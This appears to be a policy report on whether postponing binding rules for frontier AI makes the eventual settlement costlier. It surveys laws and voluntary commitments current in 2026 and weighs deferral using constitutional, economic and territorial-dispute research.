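# Postponing binding rules on frontier AI and the cost of settling the disputes later

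## The disputes over frontier AI that remain undecided

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of firms doing this work in the United States at five to ten. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A developer first trains a model by running a very large computation that adjusts the model's numerical parameters until it performs well. Staff may then use the model inside the company, and the company may later release it to the public. Each stage has its own dangers and unanswered legal questions.

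A binding rule is a legal duty that an authority can enforce with penalties, orders or loss of market access. A voluntary commitment is a promise by a company or state that nobody can legally enforce. Governments have written some binding rules for frontier AI and accepted many voluntary commitments, but most have given no binding answer to several questions, such as who may stop a dangerous training run. Deferral means leaving a known dispute undecided for now. The interim default is the rule that applies in the meantime, even if that rule is only that the company decides for itself. Whether deferral makes the eventual settlement costlier and more hostile is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on which dispute is deferred and on what terms.

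Legislators need a more precise definition of a frontier model than "most capable". California's SB 53, the first American state law on the subject, defines one as a model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning (statute text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025). Ball and Ramakrishnan object that such a threshold is a poor proxy for danger. They cite o1-mini, a small 2024 OpenAI model from a line that reasons at length before answering. It outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the same threshold in an earlier California bill. Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to select companies instead, for instance by annual research spending. SB 53 partly combines the two approaches, since its heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

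### How governments defer

The simplest way to defer a dispute is to leave it out of the law. No federal AI statute in the United States names an authority that may halt a training run. In November 2026, Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, described several bipartisan proposals that had not become law, some of which included mechanisms to suspend or shut down dangerous systems.

A legislature can also pass a law that leaves the disputed point vague. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies, so somebody will have to decide later what is reasonable.

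Legislatures can delegate a disputed point to another body. New York's amended RAISE Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad authority to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Some of developers' obligations in New York therefore depend on rules the department has not yet written.

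Voluntary commitments postpone binding rules when they are used in place of them. Six technology companies signed such a commitment at the White House in September 2026. Its drafters explicitly left open whether the steps in it should become law, writing, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

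A legislature can also settle a rule but postpone its start date. In July 2026, Illinois passed a law requiring yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, but the requirement doesn't take effect until January 1, 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). This postpones less than passing no law would, because companies already know roughly what they will have to do. Still, legislators could change their minds in the almost eighteen months before the audits begin.

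### The rules that bind developers in December 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission may demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine a company merely for refusing to supply information. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that the location of a company's headquarters makes no difference.

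The duties themselves had applied since 2025, as Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, points out. For a year, then, they were law without an enforcer. Enforcement may still be thin. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the organisation Pour Demain judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. (The EU's delay of its separate duties for high-risk uses of AI does not directly affect these powers.)

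SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and relies mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Developers must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If the incident puts lives in imminent danger, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Companies may not retaliate against employees who manage these risks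 and report them to officials.

California's law holds each company to its own framework instead of setting a state safety standard, so a developer that promises little in its framework has few obligations beyond disclosure. Only the Attorney General may sue, and the penalty is capped at $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company in the upper tier. Each year, beginning by January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature whether to update the definitions, but the Legislature does not have to act on the recommendations.

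New York's RAISE Act is not yet binding. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, though she complained in a memorandum that the bill lacked "adequate specificity". She signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* recounts. The amendments brought the act closer to California's frontier AI law. From January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk, frontier developers will have to file disclosures and report safety incidents, and the largest will also have to publish frameworks and follow them.

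Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act goes further, at least as written. It also takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits begin a year later. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, neither auditor nor developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report. Wilson Sonsini's note on the act adds that the auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, and must report whether the company substantially complied. Connecticut has a narrower law on whistleblowers and internal reporting of risks.

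### What American developers do voluntarily

The US government has preferred voluntary commitments to binding rules. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directs agencies to design a testing scheme that developers can choose whether to join. Under the order, agencies measure the cyber capabilities of AI models by a classified process, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) provides that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, though Congress could still create a licensing requirement.

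By August the White House was moving ahead with the scheme, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that officials had announced no agreements with companies after a meeting on it and that the standards remained classified. The scheme may build on older arrangements. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, already has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release.

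In September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company undertakes to build internal controls over its models in training and in use, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of all these measures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. Its terms resemble parts of the Illinois act, but no authority can penalise a signatory for failing to hire the auditor.

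The signatories also agreed to meet regularly and set common standards, which may bring them into conflict with competition law. Mondaq reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation. The lawyer Huijts thinks that carefully structured talks on safety standards may be lawful in Europe if they do not keep new firms out.

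No binding treaty between states limits the training or release of frontier models, or gives one government the right to inspect another's.

### The open disputes

Six disputes remain: government power to block a model, testing before release, rules for internal use and training, liability, preemption, and international verification.

The EU has decided whether regulators can block a model, while the United States has improvised. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and that officials lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that enforces safety testing. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a self-regulatory body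 modeled on FINRA, through which American securities brokers police themselves. In September OpenAI confirmed that the big labs were working on a standards body (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. A draft bill from Anthropic would allow blocking, but it sets the bar so high that critics doubt anyone would ever use the power.

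Ramzanali and Lenhart's reply to the FINRA proposal seems right as far as it goes. FINRA enforces statutes that Congress passed, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it. A body of AI companies without that backing could publish standards and perhaps expel members, but it could not stop a company from leaving.

Testing before release divides people less in principle, since the accord's signatories have all promised some outside evaluation. The dispute is over whether testing should be compulsory, and who should choose and pay the tester. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by voluntary arrangement, and Mondaq reports that Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to it before release, a first for a major model. Supporters of a legal duty can cite that decision, while those who would wait can cite the limits of the tests. In NPR's *This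 is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, says it is hard to learn anything from a test beyond the specific settings in which it took place. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex. Illinois nonetheless requires audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", though evaluators still lack a uniform set of rules.

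Most existing duties apply when a model is released, so they cover training and internal use only lightly. Huijts argues that the EU's AI Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before a model goes on the market, so an accident in a test environment could fall outside it. California requires a public report only when a developer makes a model available to others. For a model that stays inside the company, the state receives a confidential summary, which is exempt from its public records law. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the best reason for regulating earlier stages: if dangerous properties appear, they are likely to appear during training, when they are hardest for both developers and outsiders to detect. They also warn that companies might tune their training to stay just under a computation threshold, and that regulators checking for this would impose heavy burdens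 without a matching gain in safety. This objection is much stronger against policing models by computation than against supervising the company as a whole, which Ball and Ramakrishnan propose.

The dispute over liability, or who pays after a disaster, came closest to being settled in 2024. California's SB 1047 would have required frontier developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and would have let the attorney general seek damages from those who failed. The governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, penalises developers who fail to publish or report what it requires, tell the truth about risk or follow their own frameworks, but leaves all other legal duties unchanged. One camp wants a statute to establish a duty of care in advance, while the other would rely on the ordinary law of negligence. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe SB 1047 as either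 creating such duties or codifying ones that already existed. If they already existed, California's courts may one day find that developers owed them even without the bill.

Preemption means a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject. An executive order of December 11, 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The Justice Department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and a bipartisan draft bill of June 2026 would temporarily suspend certain state AI laws (Pillsbury, 2026). OpenAI instead proposes writing recent and pending state laws into federal law, which it calls "reverse federalism" (Khan, Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).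 Anthropic's draft would override state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. California's SB 53 already gives way wherever federal law preempts it, and it lets developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule if the state approves one. There is not yet a federal statute that would preempt these state laws.

International verification would mean checking that companies and states abroad keep to agreed limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for AI to improve more slowly, with global coordination and outside evaluators to confirm that developers keep their safety commitments. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, offered to discuss this with the labs and to work with countries such as Canada and Britain on evaluation. Trump's stated view leaves little room for international verification. "Whoever wins super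 intelligence wins," he said at the signing of the accord, and he expected no second place. Inspection could also expose commercial and military secrets, and even a government that favoured limits would hesitate to risk that.

### Four parts of the cost of resolution

Ramzanali and Lenhart also offer the most recent version of the case against deferral. They borrow from "technical debt", the programmer Ward Cunningham's term for software shortcuts that make each later change more expensive, and argue that legislators have built up a "regulatory debt" by stretching old laws over new industries. In 1974 Congress wrote principles of fair data handling into law for federal agencies but not for private companies. Narrow privacy statutes followed, one sector or scandal at a time. The history is real, but nobody has measured how much delay adds to the cost of regulating later, and "cost" covers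 several things that need not rise or fall together.

The cost of resolution is everything the parties pay when they finally settle a dispute. It has four parts. Decision cost is what it takes to reach agreement, including time, concessions and the risk that talks collapse. Error cost is the loss from having chosen the wrong rule. Adaptation cost is what companies and agencies spend to bring existing products and practices into line with the rule. Conflict cost is the price of open fighting, in court or outside it. For a settlement at time t,

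R(t) = D(t) + E(t) + A(t) + C(t),

and the claim that deferral costs more later becomes the claim that R is larger at the later date than it would have been at the earlier one.

The AI disputes already provide small examples of each part of the cost. New York incurred a decision cost when it took nine months to get from a passed bill to a final text, with the governor extracting amendments along the way. A computation threshold that misses o1-mini carries an error cost, which California would have borne if SB 1047 had become law. Skadden observes that the late start of the Illinois audits gives developers time to build compliance programmes, which should lower the cost of adapting. The lawsuit over Colorado's law is an example of conflict.

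Waiting can raise some of the costs of settling a dispute and lower others. In an invented example, a rule today would cost 12 units: 2 in negotiation, 8 in likely mistakes, 1 in adaptation and 1 in litigation. Three years later, negotiation would cost 3, mistakes 3, adaptation 3 and litigation 2. The dispute would be more hostile and companies would have more to rebuild, but the total would fall to 11 because legislators would know more. The benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known is called its option value. Entrenchment, the process by which a dispute becomes harder to settle as it ages, works against this benefit. There may also be a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because a side that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise to keep it. Both problems would show up first in the costs of negotiation and litigation.

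The formula counts only the parties' costs at the settlement, so harm that a model causes during the wait must be assessed separately. The cost of settling a dispute could fall while the interim default was doing serious damage, and anyone deciding whether to wait would have to weigh both.

A historian can look for evidence of each part of the cost: failed bills and lengthening talks for decision cost, repeals and corrections for error cost, spending on conversion for adaptation, and lawsuits and defiance for conflict. Comparing early and late settlements is harder than counting these, because legislators tend to put off the disputes that were hard to begin with. Late settlements could therefore look expensive even if the delay added nothing. The most useful cases are those where different places settled much the same dispute at different dates, or where someone recorded what a settlement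 would have cost before the delay began.

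## Why postponing can be the better choice

Constitution writers often put off hard questions. Ginsburg and Dixon (2011), in *Deciding not to decide*, studied "by law" clauses, which name a subject in the constitution but leave its content to future legislators. For example, El Salvador's constitution of 1883 gave every citizen the vote but left the exercise of that right to a later statute. Ginsburg and Dixon argue that drafters give up this control over their country's future because deferral saves decision costs and error costs.

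Decision costs are high because the parties negotiating a constitution often distrust one another, conceal what they would accept and hold out for better terms, sometimes against a deadline. They may still agree that the law should cover a subject without agreeing on what it should say. American federalists and anti-federalists disagreed about how far federal courts should reach, but both could accept a clause letting Congress decide whether to create lower federal courts. Deferral also lowers the stakes, since the side that concedes can try again in the next legislature, where it needs only an ordinary majority.

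Drafters may misjudge their own interests as well as the country's. In the 1990s Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party, then in opposition, pushed for constitutional limits on the president because it expected to do better in parliamentary elections. In 2000 it won the presidency and had to govern under the limits it had demanded. Legislators who decide later know more, and they can correct a mistake by passing another statute.

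### What 981 constitutions can and cannot tell us

Ginsburg and Dixon checked 120 issues in each of 981 national constitutions from a database that goes back to 1789. About 59 percent left at least one of those issues to ordinary law, and these deferred 3.88 issues on average. Drafters have come to defer more, from a mean of 1.56 clauses in constitutions written before 1919 to 3.50 in those written after the Second World War. The most common subject was the qualifications for citizenship, which a quarter of the deferring constitutions left to statute. Drafters also tended to leave out figures such as legislators' pay and judges' retirement ages, which inflation and longer lives would soon have made outdated.

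Ginsburg and Dixon tested whether deferral helps constitutions last by estimating a hazard model, a statistical method that relates various features to the risk that a country will replace its constitution in a given year. Each additional by-law clause was associated with a 5 percent lower risk of replacement (a hazard ratio of 0.95), other measured features being equal. These ratios multiply, so four additional clauses would be associated with a risk about 19 percent lower (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81).

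This association doesn't prove that deferral preserves constitutions. Drafters who trust future parliaments are more likely to leave matters to them, and they probably live in countries where almost any constitution would have lasted. The model controls for democracy, ethnic fragmentation, energy use and the lifespan of earlier constitutions, among other things, but it has no measure of trust and leaves out political shocks. Ginsburg and Dixon suspect that very heavy deferral shortens a constitution's life, and their cases include bad experiences in Iraq, Brazil and Afghanistan as well as a smoother one in Australia. Survival is also an imperfect measure of cost, because a constitution can last for decades while a question it left open continues to cause harm.

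Ginsburg and Dixon found no significant link between a constitution's lifespan and its vagueness, which they measured roughly by the number of words per topic. They suggest that vague wording leaves the decision to courts, which may know less than legislators about the policy in question, though they acknowledge that the result may be an artifact of their reduced model. If the data favour any kind of postponement, it is the kind that specifies who will decide later. Unlike Congress's silence about who may halt a training run, New York's delegation of rulemaking to its Department of Financial Services resembles a by-law clause.

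### Abortion in Kenya and land in South Africa

Ginsburg and Dixon use Kenya to illustrate the danger of deciding too much. Neither the country's old constitution nor the first draft of its replacement, released in November 2009, mentioned abortion. Members of parliament then added a ban with an exception only where the mother's life was in danger. In February 2010 the committee of experts drafting the text widened the exceptions to cover emergency treatment and the mother's health. Churches campaigned for a "no" vote in the referendum, and by spring many observers feared that the whole constitution would fail, largely because of this clause.

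The constitution passed with 67 percent of the vote. Ginsburg and Dixon think the margin would have been wider if the drafters had left abortion out, which is plausible but can't be tested. The disputed clause in the experts' draft also allowed abortion wherever "any other written law" permitted it, which left part of the question to parliament. This evidently did little to calm people who objected to the rest of the clause.

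The drafters of South Africa's constitution deferred the decision on how to redistribute land. When the parties negotiated an interim constitution at the end of apartheid, the National Party wanted to protect existing property rights and allow redistribution only on market terms. An important faction of the African National Congress thought redistribution essential to the new democracy. By 1996, when the permanent constitution was due, the greater worry was that a badly designed land programme might damage the food supply and export earnings. The drafters therefore required the state to take reasonable measures to widen access to land and left the design of the programme to the legislature.

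Governments could then change the scheme by ordinary means. They replaced grants that had favoured poor individuals with a system that offered more help to larger groups of applicants and black entrepreneurs in farming. Many supporters of land reform criticised the change, so the flexibility that Ginsburg and Dixon admire did not please everyone the clause was meant to help. People without land also bore the risk of each experiment, and a calculation of what the drafters saved would not count that risk.

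### Permanent deals and unfinished arguments

In 1998 the political scientist James Fearon argued that when states bargain, a long future makes an agreement easier to enforce but harder to reach. A state that cheats stands to lose years of cooperation, but each side will also live with the terms for longer and so has more to gain by holding out for better ones. Suppose a clause is worth 1 unit a year to whichever side wins it. In a two-year deal the clause is worth only 2 units, so neither side would accept losing 5 units to delay in order to win it. In a twenty-year deal it is worth 20 units (ignoring any discount for the future), and holding out may be worthwhile.

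On this reasoning, a company that expects a federal AI statute to last thirty years should fight over every line. This supports postponing a permanent rule, but it equally supports passing a provisional one, which lowers the stakes without leaving the question open.

Another way to make agreement easier is to settle the rule and postpone the argument about why it is right. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an "incompletely theorized agreement". In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed such agreements between researchers who worry mainly about present harms from AI, such as biased algorithms, and those who worry about much more capable future systems. They think the approach suits cases where the underlying dispute looks intractable and the practical need is urgent, and they cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a precedent. They expect the two groups to find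 common ground on military AI, disinformation and norms for publishing research that others could misuse.

Two legislators can both vote for the reporting duty in California's SB 53 even if one worries only about weapons of mass destruction and the other only about models that escape control.

Stix and Maas acknowledge that the parties may not know where their agreement ends until a new question breaks it. Agreeing early may also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. Worst of all, the parties may agree only on a principle, such as that developers should act responsibly, which ends the discussion without producing a policy. Stix and Maas also do not recommend waiting. They warn that the field will become more rigid as public perceptions and interests take shape, and they want the communities to cooperate before then.

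### Option value and the Collingridge dilemma

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a precise account of why keeping a choice open can be worthwhile. They considered whether to develop a natural area. Development would destroy it permanently, but an area left alone could still be developed later. If better information about the area's value is expected, a positive expected return isn't enough to justify building now, because building removes the chance to use that information. Even for a planner who is indifferent to risk, the return must also cover the value of keeping that chance, which is called the option value of waiting.

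Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, derive a general rule for such decisions, which is to wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate and to act when the two rates become equal. Their discount rate can include hazards as well as impatience. For a legislature, the reward would grow as each further month of evidence made better binding rules possible. The hazards would include a disaster in the meantime, or the loss of the majority that was willing to act. A good case for postponing therefore expires once learning slows down, so somebody has to watch for that slowdown.

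How Arrow and Fisher's argument applies to AI depends on which act is irreversible. A developer may see regulation as irreversible, because laws are hard to repeal and a lost lead is hard to recover. But once a company has published a model's numerical parameters for anyone to copy, it cannot recall the model. If it is easier to repeal a rule than to undo a release, option value favours imposing the rule first.

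Not every delay preserves an option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how firms adopt AI, cites earlier management research for the conditions: a real option requires a credible right to act later, a limit on the losses, and a meaningful decision still to come. A legislature that postpones a rule on dangerous training runs meets these conditions only if it will still have the power to impose one, if the harm in the meantime is bounded, and if something will bring the question back before the legislature. The firms in the paper can also pay for a limited pilot instead of committing or waiting. A pilot teaches them about their own operations, whereas a firm that merely waits builds no capability of its own.

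In 1980, David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling technology that now carries his name. Early on, people can easily change a technology but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. The Collingridge dilemma alone supports neither early regulation nor humility, though it is often used to argue for early regulation and nearly as often for humility. The right date for rules depends on whether people are learning about the technology faster than it is becoming hard to change, which varies from one dispute to another.

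### A worked example

A small model makes the trade-off explicit. Let p be the chance that the rule legislators now favour is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and D0 the cost of reaching a decision today. The expected cost of acting now is

D0 + (1 − p)L.

Waiting brings some harm H in the meantime and a later decision cost D1. With probability q, the wait reveals the truth and legislators choose the right rule. Otherwise they adopt the rule they favoured all along and run the same risk of error as before. The expected cost of waiting is

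H + D1 + (1 − q)(1 − p)L.

Subtracting one from the other, waiting is cheaper when

q(1 − p)L > H + D1 − D0.

The left side is the option value, which is the chance that the favoured rule is wrong and waiting exposes the mistake, multiplied by the loss avoided. The right side is the harm during the wait plus any increase in the cost of deciding. Adaptation and open conflict have no terms of their own, but a reader who expects them to grow can add the increase to D1.

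In an example with invented numbers, p = 0.6, L = 100, q = 0.5, H = 5 and D0 = 10. Acting now costs 10 + 40 = 50. If the later decision costs D1 = 20, waiting costs 5 + 20 + 20 = 45, which is less than acting now. If D1 = 30, waiting costs 55, which is more. The two options cost the same at D1 = 25, so waiting is still better here if the dispute becomes twice as costly to settle, but not if it becomes three times as costly. Positions may harden, companies may make investments that depend on there being no rule, and one side may gain power, and any of these would raise D1.

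In the model so far, a wrong rule is permanent. Suppose instead that legislators can correct it once the truth is known, which limits the total loss to 40, and that the truth is just as likely to emerge with the rule in force as without it. The expected loss from a wrong rule falls from 100 to 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 100 = 70, and the expected loss from acting now is 10 + 0.4 × 70 = 38. This is lower than the expected loss from waiting, even when D1 is only 20.

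| Case | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| D1 = 20 | 50 | 45 |
| D1 = 30 | 50 | 55 |
| D1 = 20, wrong rule correctable for 40 | 38 | 45 |
| D1 = 30, better evidence raises q to 0.8 | 50 | 43 |

If the cost of correction is K, which is less than L, waiting is better when q(1 − p)K > H + D1 − D0. With the numbers above and D1 at 20, K would have to exceed 75. Much of the disagreement about early AI rules is implicitly about K. Ginsburg and Dixon observe that legislators find it politically harder to reverse a constitutional choice than to decide an open question. Ordinary statutes are easier to amend, but a legislature still has to find the time and the votes. SB 53's yearly recommendations only make errors easier to spot.

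The last row of the table shows that if a modest reporting duty raised the chance of learning the truth from 0.5 to 0.8, postponing the main rule would be the better choice even at D1 = 30. But the reporting duty is itself a binding rule that somebody has to pass at the start.

The model's treatment of H is crude. A value of 5 could stand for a steady nuisance or for a 1 percent chance of a disaster that counts as 500, and the result is the same either way. Many people would weigh the two differently, particularly if the disaster were irreversible.

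### Economic models of AI

Economists have also modelled AI directly, but mostly to study how fast the technology should advance or spread, rather than when a legislature should act. Slowing the technology can require legislating sooner.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Society begins with a belief μ, the probability that a disaster lies ahead, and each quiet year lowers it:

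dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ),

where λ is the rate at which the disaster would arrive if there were one. In their numerical example μ starts at 20 percent and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average. By this equation, 20 quiet years would bring μ down to about 8 percent.

The best course is to adopt the technology first where it could do the least damage and to speed up later, when a disaster looks unlikely. In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. The faster-growing technology should spread more slowly because its capacity for damage grows along with its usefulness, and a short delay gives up little of a very long boom.

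Firms in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage they may cause. A tax set separately for each sector would correct this. Where such a tax is impractical, Acemoglu and Lensman prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that barring the technology from the most harmful sectors until a chosen date can be better than no regulation. The decades of waiting in their example are therefore a delay in using the technology, and a rule must already be in force to secure that delay. The figures deserve little weight because they rest on guesses about the size and likelihood of disaster, and on Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption, made mostly for simplicity, that society learns just as quickly however few sectors adopt the technology.

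*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, a firm learns about the dangers of a technology both by scaling it up and by letting time pass. Scaling up is risky because nobody can reverse it, while letting time pass delays the benefits. The regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or how far the firm's interests depart from society's. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee with an adaptive speed limit, capping how far the firm may scale in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in.

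They also prove that, with a finite range of technology levels, this is the only such policy that is time-consistent, meaning that the regulator would still want to carry it out later, whatever had happened in the meantime. The regulator therefore does not need to bind itself in advance. This answers the common objection that governments will abandon flexible rules under pressure, but only for a regulator that shares society's interests and can enforce the cap. Because the regulator in this model acts from the start and only the firm waits, legislators could leave the level of the cap to later evidence, but someone must have authority from the start to set it and to measure how far a developer has gone.

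Competition can make the interim more dangerous. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both favoured slowing down if their competitors did too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why firms with such preferences might keep going. In their model, two firms advance a technology at the risk of a disaster that would permanently wipe out both firms' profits. Either firm can stop permanently, and when the risk is high enough, each would rather stop if the other does.

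If each firm sees immediately when its rival stops, neither will push the technology beyond a certain limit. If firms find out slowly, racing forever can become an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm does better by stopping alone, and disaster is then certain. If each firm also strongly suspects that its rival is the kind that never stops, racing to disaster is the only equilibrium. Better detection doesn't always help, because at moderate levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. The part of Fudenberg and Koh's model described here has no legislature, so their results don't show when it would be best to pass a law. They do suggest that H depends heavily on what developers can observe of one another, and that a government that postpones the harder question of limits might still want to settle the question of monitoring.

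### The strongest case for patience

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) make the best current argument for postponing binding rules. They would avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building up the government's ability to regulate it well if the need becomes clear. Their main reason is that governments are bad at predicting technology. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. The American government's hands-off approach to the early internet has held up better. They also argue that regulatory regimes are hard to change, and they sympathise with the view that heavy regulation of nuclear power kept out a clean source of energy and so led to many deaths.

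In the terms of the worked example, Winter and Bullock believe that p is low and K is high, and both values favour waiting. For instance, lowering p from 0.6 to 0.5 raises the option value from 20 to 25 when a wrong rule is permanent. Their historical examples are well chosen but one-sided, since a list of technologies that governments regulated too late would support regulating earlier. They partly concede this, noting that nobody would leave the private ownership of nuclear weapons to the market.

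Winter and Bullock's case for postponing restrictions on developers is strong because they also want governments to start preparing now. Recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and designing lawful powers all take years, and they warn that a government that starts only when the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late. They would have governments spend almost without limit on preparation, because even a small chance of improving such a large transition would be worth the cost. They want officials to have better information and flexible legal authority before a crisis, and some of that requires legislation now.

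Another argument for postponing is that AI may change society slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of social change will depend more on how quickly people and organisations adapt. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. An earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology*, put the large economic and social effects on a timescale of decades. It also warned that drastic measures premised on uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble past technologies.

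If Kapoor and colleagues are right, H may be small for many uses of AI, and early adopters will supply evidence before most of the economy has changed. That would favour postponing some rules, but they do not conclude this themselves. They want serious reform of existing institutions and call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They also accept that slowing change can gain valuable time, and object only when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself.

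Slow adoption also limits only some of the harm. If hospitals take ten years to adopt an AI system, regulators have ten years to watch how it performs there. But an accident during training, or an attack using a stolen model, could happen before most hospitals had adopted it.

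## Why old disputes are harder to settle

Waiting makes sense only if the dispute will not be too much harder to settle later. Political scientists have studied how territorial disputes change with age. Hassner (2006), in *The Path to Intractability*, asked why these disputes become harder to resolve over time, even when the land has little strategic or economic value.

Hassner cites a dataset of 160 territorial disputes that he compiled with Ann Hironaka. States settled nearly 50 percent of these disputes within 20 years, another 6 percent by year 40, and another 5 percent by year 75. Of the disputes still open at year 20, states settled about 12 percent by year 40. Of those still open at year 40, they settled about 11 percent by year 75, but this took 35 years, so the rate was about 7 percent per 20 years.

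The drop after year 20 is too large to be due to chance. The later figures are less reliable because they are based on only about ten settlements in one period and eight in the other.

### How land becomes indivisible

Hassner argues that old disputes are harder to settle because the parties come to see the land differently. At first they may regard a disputed region as a collection of towns, valleys and ports, some of which they could trade away. Later they see it as a single whole, so that losing any part seems to damage the rest. Its boundaries also become clearer. Both governments can claim success when a frontier is vague, but a familiar line on a map makes each concession visible. Finally, a government that might once have accepted money or land elsewhere comes to insist on the territory itself.

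Land that has gone through all this is close to what political scientists call indivisible, which means the parties cannot split it, share it or accept compensation for it. In this report's terms, the decision cost has risen, and the conflict cost may rise with it.

Hassner thinks an observer can forecast how hard a young territorial dispute will be to resolve later by looking at how the parties perceive the territory's integrity, boundaries and value at the outset, and whether physical obstacles limit expansion and settlement there. He does not claim to predict when a dispute will end, since he treats resolutions as chance events whose causes lie outside the process of entrenchment.

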